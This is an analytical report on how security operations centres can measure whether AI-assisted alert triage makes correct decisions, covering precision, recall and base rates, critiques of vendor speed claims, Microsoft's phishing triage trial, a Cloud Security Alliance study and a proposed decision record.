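# Checking decision quality in AI-assisted security operations

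## What security teams decide and what alert counts leave out

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Monitoring software raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule, such as a login from an unusual country or a program that begins to encrypt files in bulk. Most alerts concern harmless activity. For years analysts worked through them by hand, but many teams now pass part of the work to AI systems, which collect the relevant logs, write up the case and give a verdict. In some teams, these systems also close the alert or block the suspected attacker.

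Security teams tend to describe the gain from AI as a reduced workload, with fewer alerts left for people and less time spent on each. Teams were already measuring their work by counts before they adopted AI. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that the number of incidents handled had been the metric SOCs most often reported for ten years running, and objected that it "measures volume, not value". Only about 150 of that year's 444 respondents answered the section on metrics (SANS Institute, 2026), but the result has been the same every year.

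A team that closed every alert without reading it would score very well on both workload measures. Neither measures whether the team's decisions were right, and checking that requires knowing what the decisions are.

### From alert to closure

A hypothetical SOC receives 500 alerts a day, or 45,000 in a 90-day quarter. At 2:10 one morning, it receives an alert that somebody has used an accounts clerk's login from a country where she has never worked.

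That alert depended on a decision made months earlier, when an engineer wrote the detection rule and chose how unusual a location must be to trigger it. With a high enough threshold, there would have been no alert to judge.

The next step is triage, the first judgement on whether to close an alert as harmless or pass it on for investigation. This login looks like many others from staff who are travelling or whose software routes their traffic through another country, but the analyst on shift passes it on.

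During the investigation he decides what to look up, when to stop looking and what the findings mean. He learns that the clerk has no travel booked, that her account gained administrator rights twelve minutes after the login, and that it then began copying files out in bulk. Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026), an article from a security company, uses nearly the same sequence, in which the odd login looks like nothing on its own but the three events together look like an attack. An analyst who had stopped at the login would have had a plausible harmless explanation. Such explanations are sometimes correct. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, an article promoting the vendor Exaforce, describes suspicious activity on a customer's cloud account from a residential internet address that belonged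 to a shared workspace for the customer's own employees.

The analyst must now decide whether to escalate the case, which means passing it to a more senior analyst or an incident response team. The responders who receive it decide on containment, which means limiting a suspected attack. They can disable the clerk's account, isolate her computer from the network, do both, or watch a little longer to learn what else the attacker controls. Disabling the account will stop the clerk from paying suppliers in the morning if the verdict was wrong, but waiting will let the attacker take more files if it was right. When the team closes the case, it decides what the case turned out to be, whether the attacker still has another way in, and what to write down.

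Analysts can close an alert before the last step, though. If the analyst had closed this one at triage, nobody would have made the later decisions or been in a position to correct his. A wrong closure is one where an alert is closed as harmless but a careful review would have escalated it. It ends the process while the attack continues, whereas wrongly passing an alert on takes up half an hour of somebody's time.

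### Three arrangements for the AI

The AI has the least authority when it gathers evidence and recommends a verdict, and an analyst decides. The vendor Dropzone AI sells its product this way. In ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, its international vice-president Brett Candon describes a "read-only, investigate-only mode" in which the AI has no privileges to change anything. The analyst is a safeguard as long as she avoids over-reliance, which means accepting wrong verdicts that an independent check would have caught.

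Other teams let the AI close alerts it judges harmless on its own and send only the rest to people. This saves much more labour because nobody reads the closed alerts, but it also means that nobody notices a mistake among them unless the team goes back and checks.

Or the AI may contain threats on its own. In the invented case, it would disable the clerk's account within seconds of the file copying, long before a person had opened the alert. A team can learn something about unnecessary containment from complaints, because a clerk who cannot log in calls the help desk. Complaints reveal almost nothing about wrong closures, because closing an alert about a real attack prompts no such call.

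One SOC can run all of these at once for different types of alert, though most teams keep fairly tight control over the AI. Help Net Security's *Gartner*, an article by the vendor Prophet Security, reports that 57% of respondents to the company's own 2026 survey said a human must review every AI decision before an alert is closed. On response actions, 13% limited the AI to read-only triage, 44% let it recommend actions for a human to carry out, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions and 13% extended that to medium-risk ones. No respondent granted full, unsupervised autonomy. The four answers add up to 100%, so apparently 43% already allow some action without a person.

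In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), Matt Bromiley, who wrote a separate SANS survey on AI, says practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but "far less comfortable letting it confirm a true positive", that is, declare an attack real. AI needs much the same skill to close an alert, even though letting it do so can look like a more modest step, because it cannot safely call an alert harmless unless it can recognise the attacks among the alerts it sees.

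### Counting right and wrong verdicts

An AI verdict is the AI's conclusion that an alert is malicious or harmless, whether that conclusion is a recommendation or takes effect automatically. To score it, a team needs a reference verdict, which is the best available answer about the alert, reached through careful review. The AI verdict is correct when the two agree. It can be wrong in two ways, which the counts below show separately for 1,000 alerts, or two days' work, at the invented SOC. Ten of the alerts are attacks, a number chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

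| | Malicious by reference verdict | Harmless by reference verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI verdict: malicious** | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| **AI verdict: harmless** | 2 | 950 | 952 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of truly malicious cases that the AI identified as malicious (8 of 10, or 80%). Precision is the share of cases the AI judged malicious that truly were (8 of 48, or about 17%). Overall accuracy is the share of all cases, malicious or benign, that the AI judged correctly (958 of 1,000, or 95.8%).

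Now suppose the SOC stops using the AI and closes every alert as harmless. It is right about all 990 harmless alerts and wrong about the 10 attacks, so its accuracy is 99% and its recall is zero. Closing every alert has higher accuracy here than using an AI that catches four attacks in five, and it will whenever attacks are rare enough.

The share of correct closures is misleading in the same way. If the SOC acts on every verdict in the table, it closes 952 alerts, 950 of them correctly. A manager could truthfully report that 99.8% of closures were correct even though the SOC missed a fifth of the attacks.

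Rarity also drags down precision. Write *p* for the base rate (the share of alerts that are attacks), *r* for recall and *f* for the share of harmless alerts that the AI wrongly judges malicious. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

In the table, *p* is 1%, *r* is 80% and *f* is 40 in 990, about 4%. With the same *r* and *f*, precision drops to about 2% if one alert in 1,000 is an attack, or about one real attack in every fifty alarms. It rises to 95% on a test set in which half the cases are attacks. A precision figure without a base rate is therefore almost useless for predicting how the AI would do in another SOC.

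Published base rates exist for some kinds of alert. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that 94.1% of alerts about employees' use of AI tools were noise and 5.8% were genuine security risks. A team that closed all of these alerts unread would be right about 94% of the time. These figures should not be applied to alerts about logins or malware, and a genuine risk is not always an attack.

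In *AI Use in Cybersecurity Jumped From 50% to 78% in a Year* (2026), its announcement of the survey Bromiley wrote, the SANS Institute urges teams to track precision and recall instead of measuring success by how much AI they have deployed. Precision is easier to measure because people investigate the 48 flagged alerts anyway and learn which ones were real attacks. To measure recall, somebody has to find the 2 attacks among the 952 alerts that the SOC has already closed.

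### How alert volume can fall

Suppose that some months after the invented SOC starts using the AI, the number of alerts waiting for an analyst has dropped from 500 a day to 300. The drop could have quite different causes.

The SOC may have better filtering because its engineers have learned what normal business activity looks like and stopped the rules from matching it, in which case the missing 200 alerts were all harmless. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends this kind of tuning in an advisory quoted in Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. CISA staff had played the attacker at two organisations. ITPro's *The perfect SOC* reports that analysts at the one with well-tuned alerts isolated the affected workstations and contained the threat within 20 minutes. The other organisation was receiving thousands of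 false positives (alerts about harmless activity), many of them ranked as more severe than the alerts the intruders set off, and its SOC never detected the intrusion.

A team may also have switched detection rules off. Prophet Security reports in Help Net Security that up to 40% of the organisations it surveyed had disabled specific rules because they lacked the capacity to deal with the results. Prophet distinguishes retiring a rule that has never led to an escalation, which it calls sound engineering, from dropping one because nobody was reading its alerts. The two cases can be hard to tell apart, because a rule whose alerts nobody reads will never lead to an escalation either. Switching rules off also distorts the measurements, because an attack that raises no alert does not appear in the table above. If one rule had produced the alerts for both missed attacks, disabling it would have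 increased measured recall from 80% to 100%, even though the same ten attacks were under way.

The remaining possibility is that the SOC receives as many alerts as ever and closes more of them without proper investigation. For example, in CISA's test, staff at the organisation with the flood of false positives eventually reviewed alerts that the intruders had caused on one server. They could not work out who owned the server or what it was for, and they marked the alerts as a false positive. The detection rule had worked, but the staff treated activity they could not explain as harmless. An AI that has to give a verdict on incomplete records can make the same mistake.

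Estimates of how many alerts are never investigated vary. Respondents to Prophet's survey put the share at 28%, while ITPro reports 55% from Dropzone's survey. Prophet and Dropzone both sell AI that investigates alerts, and both rely on what respondents say about their own teams. About 60% of Prophet's respondents also said that an alert they had missed or never investigated had proved material.

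These changes all look the same on a chart of daily alert volume. Only better filtering is clearly an improvement, and only if someone has checked that the filter removes nothing but harmless activity.

### The NCSC's case against ticket counts

In April 2026 Dave Chismon, chief technology officer for architecture at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued that the usual metrics can cause harm. His post was titled *Could your choice of metrics be harming your SOC?*, according to a summary by the consultancy Steelwise, *The only SOC metric that matters, according to the NCSC*. Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC* reports that he began with organisations' tendency to choose measures that are easy to present as numbers to people outside security. Many of these measures come from IT service desks, where each request becomes a ticket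 and the job is to close tickets quickly.

In a SOC, the same measure rewards the wrong behaviour, because an analyst judged on how many tickets she processes, or how quickly she closes them, does best by marking alerts as false positives and moving on. Chismon has similar complaints about two other popular measures. Counting detection rules encourages people to write poor ones, which produce more false positives. Measuring log volume can create a false sense of coverage and, as Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* (2026) adds, may shorten how long the SOC can keep useful data.

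He would instead report whether the SOC detects and responds to attacks promptly, using time to detect (from the start of an attack to its discovery) and time to respond. He admits that these are tricky to measure because attacks should very rarely get inside a well-defended organisation, so he suggests simulating attacks. He would still let managers track ticket numbers from week to week to see how the service is coping, but not share them outside the SOC or, "arguably", with the analysts themselves, in case people start treating them as targets.

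This argument is about people's incentives. An AI has no appraisal to worry about, but a manager judged on how quickly alerts close has a strong reason to lower the amount of evidence the AI needs to close one. The pressure Chismon describes could then affect thousands of alerts at once, without any analyst feeling hurried.

His preferred metrics can mislead too. Google Cloud warns against treating the time to address an alert as the time to detect an attack, because analysts who are pushed to address alerts faster miss things. Average detection times also leave out attacks that nobody detects. Suppose the invented SOC faces ten attacks, detects eight of them in 20 minutes each and closes the other two as harmless. Its average time to detect is 20 minutes, because the two missed attacks have no detection time. A SOC that detected the same eight just as quickly and found the other two after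 a week would report an average of about 34 hours, roughly a hundred times longer, even though it caught more attacks.

The research firm Forrester says in *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* that a metric is useless until you compare it with a related one. Time to detect, for example, belongs next to an estimate of how many attacks the SOC never detected. This is compatible with Chismon's single test, because he is describing what a SOC should report to outsiders as proof that it works, and he leaves managers free to watch other things.

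### Adoption in 2026

Most security teams now use AI, but far fewer use it in an organised way. Crowley found that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, while 36% have built them into a defined SOC workflow. SANS Institute's separate AI survey of 536 respondents found that 78% actively use AI, up from 50% a year earlier, but only 27% called their deployment mature production. The share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose from 45% to 63%. Help Net Security reports that two-thirds had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 9% had done so more than twenty times. SANS runs both surveys, but security vendors sponsor them.

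Surveys by vendors should carry less weight. Prophet reports that 40% of security teams use AI daily and another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Dropzone reports that 39% use it in full production.

Vendors like to quote a forecast by Craig Lawson and Andrew Davies, analysts at the research firm Gartner, that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028, "but only 15% will achieve measurable improvements without structured evaluation". The headline of Prophet's article in Help Net Security shortens this to say that only 15% will see results. It omits the useful part, which is that the low figure applies to teams that do not evaluate the AI in a structured way.

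Vendors' claims about speed seldom help with such an evaluation. According to the Exaforce article in Help Net Security, one customer, Invisible Technologies, cut its mean time to investigate by 95% and saves more than six full-time employees' worth of work each month. The article gives no error rate from before or after the change. It attributes the customer's trust to a record of accurate findings and gives one example, the shared workspace. A 95% cut would reduce an hour's investigation to three minutes. That is a gain if the verdicts are about as good as before, but readers can't tell from the article whether they are.

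## What trials of AI-assisted triage found about speed and accuracy

A fair comparison of speed and accuracy needs people with and without the AI to work the same cases, and reliable answers to score their decisions against. Few studies of security work meet these conditions. The most detailed is Microsoft's randomised trial of its own Phishing Triage Agent, an AI system that judges emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the product, the agent closes the reports it judges harmless and leaves the rest to analysts.

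*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it. It also reports that when the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, analysts who could see its verdict were far more likely to miss the email than those who could not.

### The phishing trial

Microsoft recruited 167 external security analysts and randomly assigned them to three groups. The 52 in the control group worked through emails in random order and were told nothing about AI. The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on each email and could read its short explanation, and their queue put the emails it flagged as malicious first. The 59 in the "Blind" group had their emails sorted the same way, but saw no verdicts or explanations and did not know that an AI had set the order.

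The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers examined them in depth and judged 11 malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, but the trial was meant to show how people respond to its mistakes, so Bono created some. He changed the agent's verdict on malicious emails to harmless and attached an explanation that suited a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation from a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He created ten of these false clearances and five false alarms.

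Each analyst judged 25 emails:

- 4 malicious emails that the agent had flagged
- 19 harmless emails that it had cleared
- 1 malicious email that it had (artificially) cleared
- 1 harmless email that it had (artificially) flagged

The agent's precision and recall in this queue were both 80% (4 out of 5), which Bono says is close to what Microsoft measures internally on large samples. The agent's perfect score on the original 93 emails is only weak evidence that it performs better than this, because an agent that catches 80% of malicious emails would catch all eleven in that set about 9% of the time. The Aware group was told in its instructions that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless ones were correct.

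Analysts had to label every email malicious or not malicious and could not go back. They earned four points for each malicious email they labeled correctly and one for each harmless email, since a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. Bono ranked them by points and by speed and multiplied the two rankings, so speed counted as much as points, which is perhaps realistic. The top tenth received $85, and anyone outside the top 30% who had made an honest effort received $35.

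### Where the speed came from

Everyone in the trial judged all 25 emails, including those the agent had cleared. Bono calculated the 6.5 figure from the measured times and error rates to estimate how the Aware group would have done under what he calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. Under that protocol, analysts see only the emails the agent flags, and its decisions to clear the rest stand.

The gain applies to the original sample, where 12% of emails were malicious and the agent made no mistakes. When the agent's precision and recall were 80%, the gain was 5.0 times. When the agent made no mistakes but 20% of emails were malicious, it was 4.0 times. With both changes, it was 3.1 times.

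To separate the causes, Bono applied the same calculation to the Blind group. These analysts had no verdicts, so any gain must have come from skipping the cleared emails. Skipping those emails accounted for 83% of the gain in the headline case, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the other 17%.

When analysts had to read the full queue, the Aware group took 50.5 minutes and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.471). A SOC that installed this agent and still had people read every email would therefore save little time. The Aware group divided its time differently, spending about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, against 1.9 in the control group, and 1.8 minutes on each harmless one, against 2.4. The paper labels all these times as seconds, but the figures for single emails add up to the totals only if they are minutes.

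### Recall and the productivity formula

The paper's appendix defines productivity as the number of malicious emails an analyst correctly identifies per minute. For the control group this is

$$\rho_c = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}_c}{p\,T_{c,m} + (1-p)\,T_{c,b}}$$

where *p* is the share of emails that are malicious, TPR*c* is the share of those that the analyst identifies, and the two *T*s are her average times on malicious and harmless emails. The top line is the number of attacks she finds per email read and the bottom line is the time she spends per email.

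An analyst in the Aware group reads only flagged emails, so the agent's precision, π, takes the place of *p*:

$$\rho_a = \frac{\pi \cdot \alpha}{\pi\,T_{a,\text{TP}} + (1-\pi)\,T_{a,\text{FP}}}$$

Here α is the share of correctly flagged emails that she confirms as malicious, and the *T*s are her average times on correct alarms and on false alarms. The reported gain is the second score divided by the first.

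The appendix also defines σ as the agent's recall, but σ appears in neither expression, so the assisted analyst's score does not depend on how many malicious emails never reached her.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 emails are malicious and an agent flags all 100 with no false alarms. At the trial's rates, analysts would confirm 88 of them in 280 minutes. If a much worse agent flagged only 25 of the 100, again with no false alarms, analysts would confirm 22 in 70 minutes. Both teams would score 0.31 attacks per minute, although the first would miss 12 attacks and the second would miss 78. A worse agent could even score higher if it flagged only the most obvious attacks, because analysts would probably confirm those more quickly.

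The drop from 6.5 to 5.0 when the agent became less accurate therefore reflects only its lower precision. Bono reports recall separately. Attacks found per minute is a reasonable way to value an analyst's time, but it is easy to misread because a SOC receives a limited number of malicious emails, and once the analyst has been through the flagged ones, she can't keep finding more at the same rate.

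### Mistakes with the verdict in view

Bono compared how often the Aware and control groups gave each answer on the four kinds of email.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent cleared it | Harmless | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
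| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | Harmless | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The agent helped analysts recognize ordinary harmless emails. Control analysts wrongly called 35% of them malicious, compared with 14% in the Aware group. Over a whole queue, that is about seven false alarms per analyst without the agent and three with it.

The last row shows the downside. Each analyst saw one wrongly cleared email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 people in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. The numbers are small, but a 29-percentage-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

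These emails were no harder than the others. Without the agent, analysts missed 17% of them and 18% of the malicious emails that the agent had flagged. The harmless verdict and its explanation must have caused the difference. Real mistakes by the agent could be harder to catch, because an email that fools the agent may well fool a person too. A SOC therefore shouldn't assume that its own unaided analysts would miss only 17% of such emails.

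The result fits the concerns reported in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of SOC practitioners' views on language models. Participants ranked over-reliance above hallucination, and their main concern had moved from false alarms to attacks that a trusted model might miss.

Bono concludes that analysts did not simply accept the agent's verdicts on flagged emails without checking them. They spent longer on malicious emails, and they were not significantly more likely than the control group to accept a false alarm. The extra time is fairly good evidence, but the false-alarm result is weak because each analyst saw only one false alarm. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from 13 percentage points less likely to 24 points more likely, so the trial could easily have missed a real tendency to accept false alarms.

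### Whether recall held up

When analysts see only flagged emails, an attack is acted on only if the agent flags it and an analyst agrees. Overall recall is therefore the agent's recall multiplied by the share of flagged attacks that analysts confirm. That share was 88% in the Aware group.

With a perfect agent, that gives a recall of 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono puts the improvement at 13 percentage points (p = 0.045). With the agent's recall at 80%, the figure falls to 0.70. The adjusted result is then 4 percentage points below the control group's, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono takes these results to suggest that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs".

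With a p-value of 0.497, the data are compatible with no change in recall but also with a large one, so they don't show that recall held steady. The estimate and its p-value imply a 95% interval of roughly 16 points worse to 8 points better. One of Bono's research questions was whether recall would stay within a narrow band of the manual baseline, such as 3 points either way. His estimate is outside that band, and the paper doesn't run the kind of test that could show recall had stayed inside it.

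The adjustment reduces the difference between the means from 9 points to 4. The paper's explanation is that the least experienced analysts had a recall 8 to 9 points higher than the others, and that the Aware group had fewer of them (11 of 56, against 16 of 52 in the control group). An imbalance of that size would move the comparison by about one point, and the published tables do not account for the rest.

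If analysts confirm 88% of the attacks they are shown, the same multiplication implies that the agent must flag about 90% of all attacks for the arrangement to match the control group's 0.79. Bono's 80% would fall short, as would some other AI systems, although results on different alerts are only loosely comparable. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five existing approaches to alert triage on the same 1,247 alerts. All five missed the same 26 of the 225 attacks, so none can have flagged more than about 88%. The paper's own design, AIDA, escalated 23 of those 26, so the choice of agent matters a great deal.

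The paper's strongest accuracy figure is a 77% rise in the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Most of the rise comes from precision, which went from 0.42 to 1.00. An analyst who sees only the emails the agent flagged can raise a false alarm only by confirming one of the agent's, and the agent made none on the original sample. The perfect precision therefore results from the setup and is unlikely in a live queue.

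### Who should read the cleared emails

Bono cites the 46% miss rate as a reason to hide cleared emails from analysts. He argues that if people mostly agree with the agent when it labels an email harmless, having them read it takes a lot of their time and adds little protection. He concludes that the resolve-benign protocol "strikes an optimal balance between productivity and protection".

In the trial's queue, the five flagged emails took about 14 of the Aware group's 50 minutes, so hiding the other twenty would save more than 70% of the work. But analysts who saw the agent's harmless verdict still caught 54% of its misses, which they couldn't do if those emails were hidden. Analysts who had not seen the verdict caught 83%, which suggests showing analysts the emails and hiding the verdict instead.

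The next table compares these options when the agent's recall is 80%. Its figures are calculated by combining results from different trial arms. The trial did not test the third option. That option's 83% figure comes from the control group because Bono does not publish the equivalent for the Blind group.

| What happens to cleared emails | Recall | Approximate time for 25 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.70 | 14 minutes |
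| Analysts read them and see the verdict | 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.81 | 50 minutes |
| Analysts read them without seeing the verdict | 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.87 | 62 minutes |
| No AI at all (control group, as reported) | 0.79 | 57 minutes |

When analysts read the cleared emails with the agent's verdict visible, they catch about one more attack for every two queues. This brings recall back to roughly the level analysts reached without AI, in about the same time and with fewer false alarms. Blind review, in which the reviewer sees the evidence but not the verdict, catches the most attacks but takes longer than working without the agent.

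Bono's case is therefore about analysts' time, and it gets stronger as attacks get rarer. If 12% of emails were malicious, as in the original sample, and the agent's precision and recall stayed at 80%, about one cleared email in 37 would be an attack. At the trial's speeds, analysts would spend roughly two hours reviewing cleared emails for each extra attack they caught, whether or not they saw the agent's verdict. They would spend about four minutes for each attack among the flagged emails in the trial's queue. The two-hour figure is probably an underestimate, since people may pay less attention when almost everything they read is harmless.

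Whether two hours is too much depends on how much damage a successful phishing email would do to the organisation. Instead of reading all the cleared emails, a SOC could have someone read a random tenth of them blind, which would take about five minutes per 25-email queue. This would catch few of the missed attacks, but over time it would show roughly how many there were.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

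The other large comparison tested investigation, a later stage of the work. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a not-for-profit industry body, compared analysts who used Dropzone AI's investigation product with analysts who worked manually with two standard security tools, AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. The CSA's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the AI group finished its investigations 45–61% faster and with 22–29% higher accuracy.

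A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) describes a randomized trial with 148 participants in July and August 2025. Everybody investigated the same two simulated alerts, one about access to files stored on Amazon's cloud service and the other about a series of failed logins to Entra, Microsoft's account system. Participants had to decide whether each case needed further action.

The published accuracy figures do not agree. Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reports that the AI group was right 97% of the time on the Amazon alert, against 68% for the manual group, and 85% against 63% on the Entra alert. These are gaps of 29 and 22 percentage points. The press release gives the same two gaps in the opposite order. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* gives the same results for the AI group but puts the manual group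 at 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gaps to 11 and 4 points. The manual-group figures in *SOC Analyst Fatigue* are probably right, because only they produce the gaps in the headline claim that CSA consistently repeats.

CSA also scored how thorough each investigation was, which the Microsoft trial did not attempt. Experts wrote an ideal response to each alert, and CSA drew seven criteria from these. Participants got full credit for a criterion if they clearly addressed it and none otherwise. Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. CSA attributes the falls to fatigue, but the second alert was a different kind of case and may have been harder to cover fully or better suited to Dropzone's product. Two investigations are also a short test of fatigue compared with a night shift.

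The completeness score is still a good idea, and a SOC could copy it with criteria for its own common alerts. CSA's other measure of quality, the word count of participants' notes, is weaker because when an AI can draft the notes, their length no longer shows how much checking the analyst did. Descriptions of investigative steps got 27% shorter in the manual group and 7% longer in the AI group.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. If CSA's figures are correct, manual analysts were wrong about a third of the time yet felt as sure of themselves as the AI group did. Confidence was such a poor guide to accuracy in this study that it can hardly rule out over-reliance on the AI, though Virtualization Review reads the ratings as a sign that the AI group's better results did not come from it. A better check would have been to give participants some wrong findings from the AI,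 as Microsoft did, but neither CSA's article nor its press release mentions doing this.

Dropzone had an interest in the result. In its press release, CSA presents the report as a joint one, but states that Dropzone, a corporate member that supported the project, had no influence on the content and that CSA's analysts interpreted the data. Dropzone AI calls the study "independent" and, on the same page, says that its product fully automates first-level triage. The study did not test that claim, because both alerts had already passed triage and people made the final decision on each.

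### Smaller experiments

Two smaller experiments show how easily speed results can mislead. For *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built an AI assistant for a university SOC where two of them worked as entry-level analysts. Those two processed eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and reported that the assistant cut the time by about 40%.

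The test subjects did each of eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and alternated which came first. The assistant cut the total time by 56% on the four tickets they first did by hand, and by 4% on the four they first did with the assistant. People are faster the second time they see a case, whatever tools they have. Alternating the order largely cancels this out and leaves a saving of about 36%, but the test covered only eight tickets and the subjects were the assistant's designers.

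*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four ways of explaining an AI's recommendations with 24 people, half security analysts and half graduate students. Participants were fastest with short written explanations, taking 16.7 seconds per alert and getting 71% right. With a confidence bar and an optional written explanation, they took 19.1 seconds and got 82% right. A team that chose between these two designs on speed alone would save 2.4 seconds per alert but make about 60% more mistakes. Nobody in the study worked without AI, so it cannot show whether any of the designs is better than working without AI.

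### Evidence from live operations

Trials use a few dozen cases and people who know they are in a study. Microsoft has also studied organisations that adopted its AI tools for real work. *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) covers four outcomes, two of which concern SOCs. Adoption was associated with about 23% fewer alerts per incident and about a 68% lower probability that a team would reopen a closed incident.

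The study measured real work at a larger scale than any trial has, but it could not establish that the AI caused the changes. Organisations choose whether to adopt a tool, and those that do may also be hiring staff or replacing other software. The paper acknowledges that such unobserved differences prevent a causal conclusion. Microsoft's marketing for Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security teams, nevertheless presents the first result as causal: "Copilot reduces the number of alerts per incident by 23%". The same document reports a 30% reduction in the average time the product's users take to resolve an incident, citing an earlier Microsoft study.

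Bono and colleagues had no reference verdicts, so they used reopened incidents as a stand-in for accuracy. This is sensible up to a point, because teams often reopen an incident when they discover that they closed it too early. They found a 68% drop in reopenings, but this result depends heavily on how they filtered the data. Without the filtering, the drop is 19% and is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.137).

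Even a solid drop in reopenings would be ambiguous, because a team reopens only the mistakes it notices. Suppose the invented SOC wrongly closes 90 attacks a quarter and later notices and reopens a third of them, or 30. It then adopts an AI that wrongly closes 180 a quarter. Analysts now trust closed cases more and revisit fewer of them, so they notice only one mistake in twelve. Reopenings fall from 30 to 15 even though wrong closures have doubled.

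The university team has since put its assistant into live use as well. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, studied 108 tickets that six experienced analysts chose to run through it. They estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time per ticket, but this estimate relies on analysts' own reports of how long manual work takes. The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91% of their closing reports.

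High reuse shows that the analysts found the drafts useful, but not that the drafts were right. The researchers say the analysts were not independent judges of accuracy because the assistant's reasoning had influenced them, and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

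## Recording decisions and establishing the right answer

An independent analyst who redoes an old ticket needs to know what information the first analyst had. The closing report does not reliably show this. At the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts deleted the AI's stated uncertainty from 26 of 108 reports before filing them, so a later reader could not tell that the AI had hedged. The researchers knew about the deletions only because the assistant's log had kept its drafts.

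### The decision record

The table lists the fields a SOC needs to record before it can measure anything about its decisions. The entries continue the invented case of the accounts clerk and assume that the SOC's AI recommends verdicts.

| Field | Entry in the invented case | What the SOC needs it for |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and detection rule | Login from an unusual country at 2:10; rule version 14 | Telling a change in the AI from a change in the rule |
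| Evidence available at the time | Copies of the login records up to 2:11, then of later records | Judging whether the decision was reasonable |
| AI verdict and version | Harmless, at 2:11; model and prompt versions | Precision and recall of each version |
| What the analyst saw, and when | Alert opened at 2:19, AI verdict visible | Over-reliance |
| Final decision | Escalated at 2:40 | Wrong closures and overrides |
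| Reason for override | No travel booked; administrator rights gained at 2:22 | Telling AI errors from missing information |
| Action taken | Account disabled at 2:46 | Late or unnecessary containment |
| Later corrections | Three days later, responders confirm a stolen password | The right answer as now known |

A reviewer can see from the times that the AI gave its verdict eleven minutes before the account gained administrator rights, so the AI and the analyst were judging different evidence. Without the times, this would look like a plain AI error. The remedy may be to have the AI look again after half an hour.

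The version field must record the AI's instructions as well as the model's name. In the university SOC, 55 of the 108 tickets used instructions that analysts had written, 38 used the original default, and 15 used a revised default. A single accuracy figure would have averaged three rather different systems. The reason for an override also matters because some overrides are not disagreements. In two tickets, analysts removed the AI's recommended action because it had already been taken.

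The SOC should save copies of the evidence, since logs expire and reputation services change their ratings. It should also add corrections as new entries instead of editing existing ones. The AIDA system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* keeps the evidence and every challenge to a proposed decision in an append-only ledger.

Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) give high priority to recording the actions people take during an investigation and preserving the records' integrity and provenance. Their guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The records can be in any medium, from a paper logbook to automatic session logging. For each incident, they recommend recording a summary, the technical traces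 of the attack, the status and expected timing of each assigned action, and the next steps. How long to keep evidence depends partly on whether anyone might be prosecuted and how much storage costs.

None of these recommendations mentions AI verdicts, model versions or overrides. They also apply only to incidents, which is a more serious gap for anyone measuring wrong closures, because an alert that somebody closes at triage never becomes an incident. A SOC could follow all of them and still know almost nothing about the alerts it closed. The gaps are hardly an oversight, as Nelson and colleagues explain that detailed procedures now change too often to maintain in a single static document.

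### Setting a reference verdict

Reviewers need to agree on what question they are answering before they give a reference verdict. In four of the university's tickets, the AI labelled inbound traffic malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic. Both may have been right, since the traffic could have come from an attacker and still needed no action. Reviewers should therefore record separately whether the activity was malicious and whether the SOC should have escalated it. The first answer is used to calculate recall and precision, and the second to count wrong closures.

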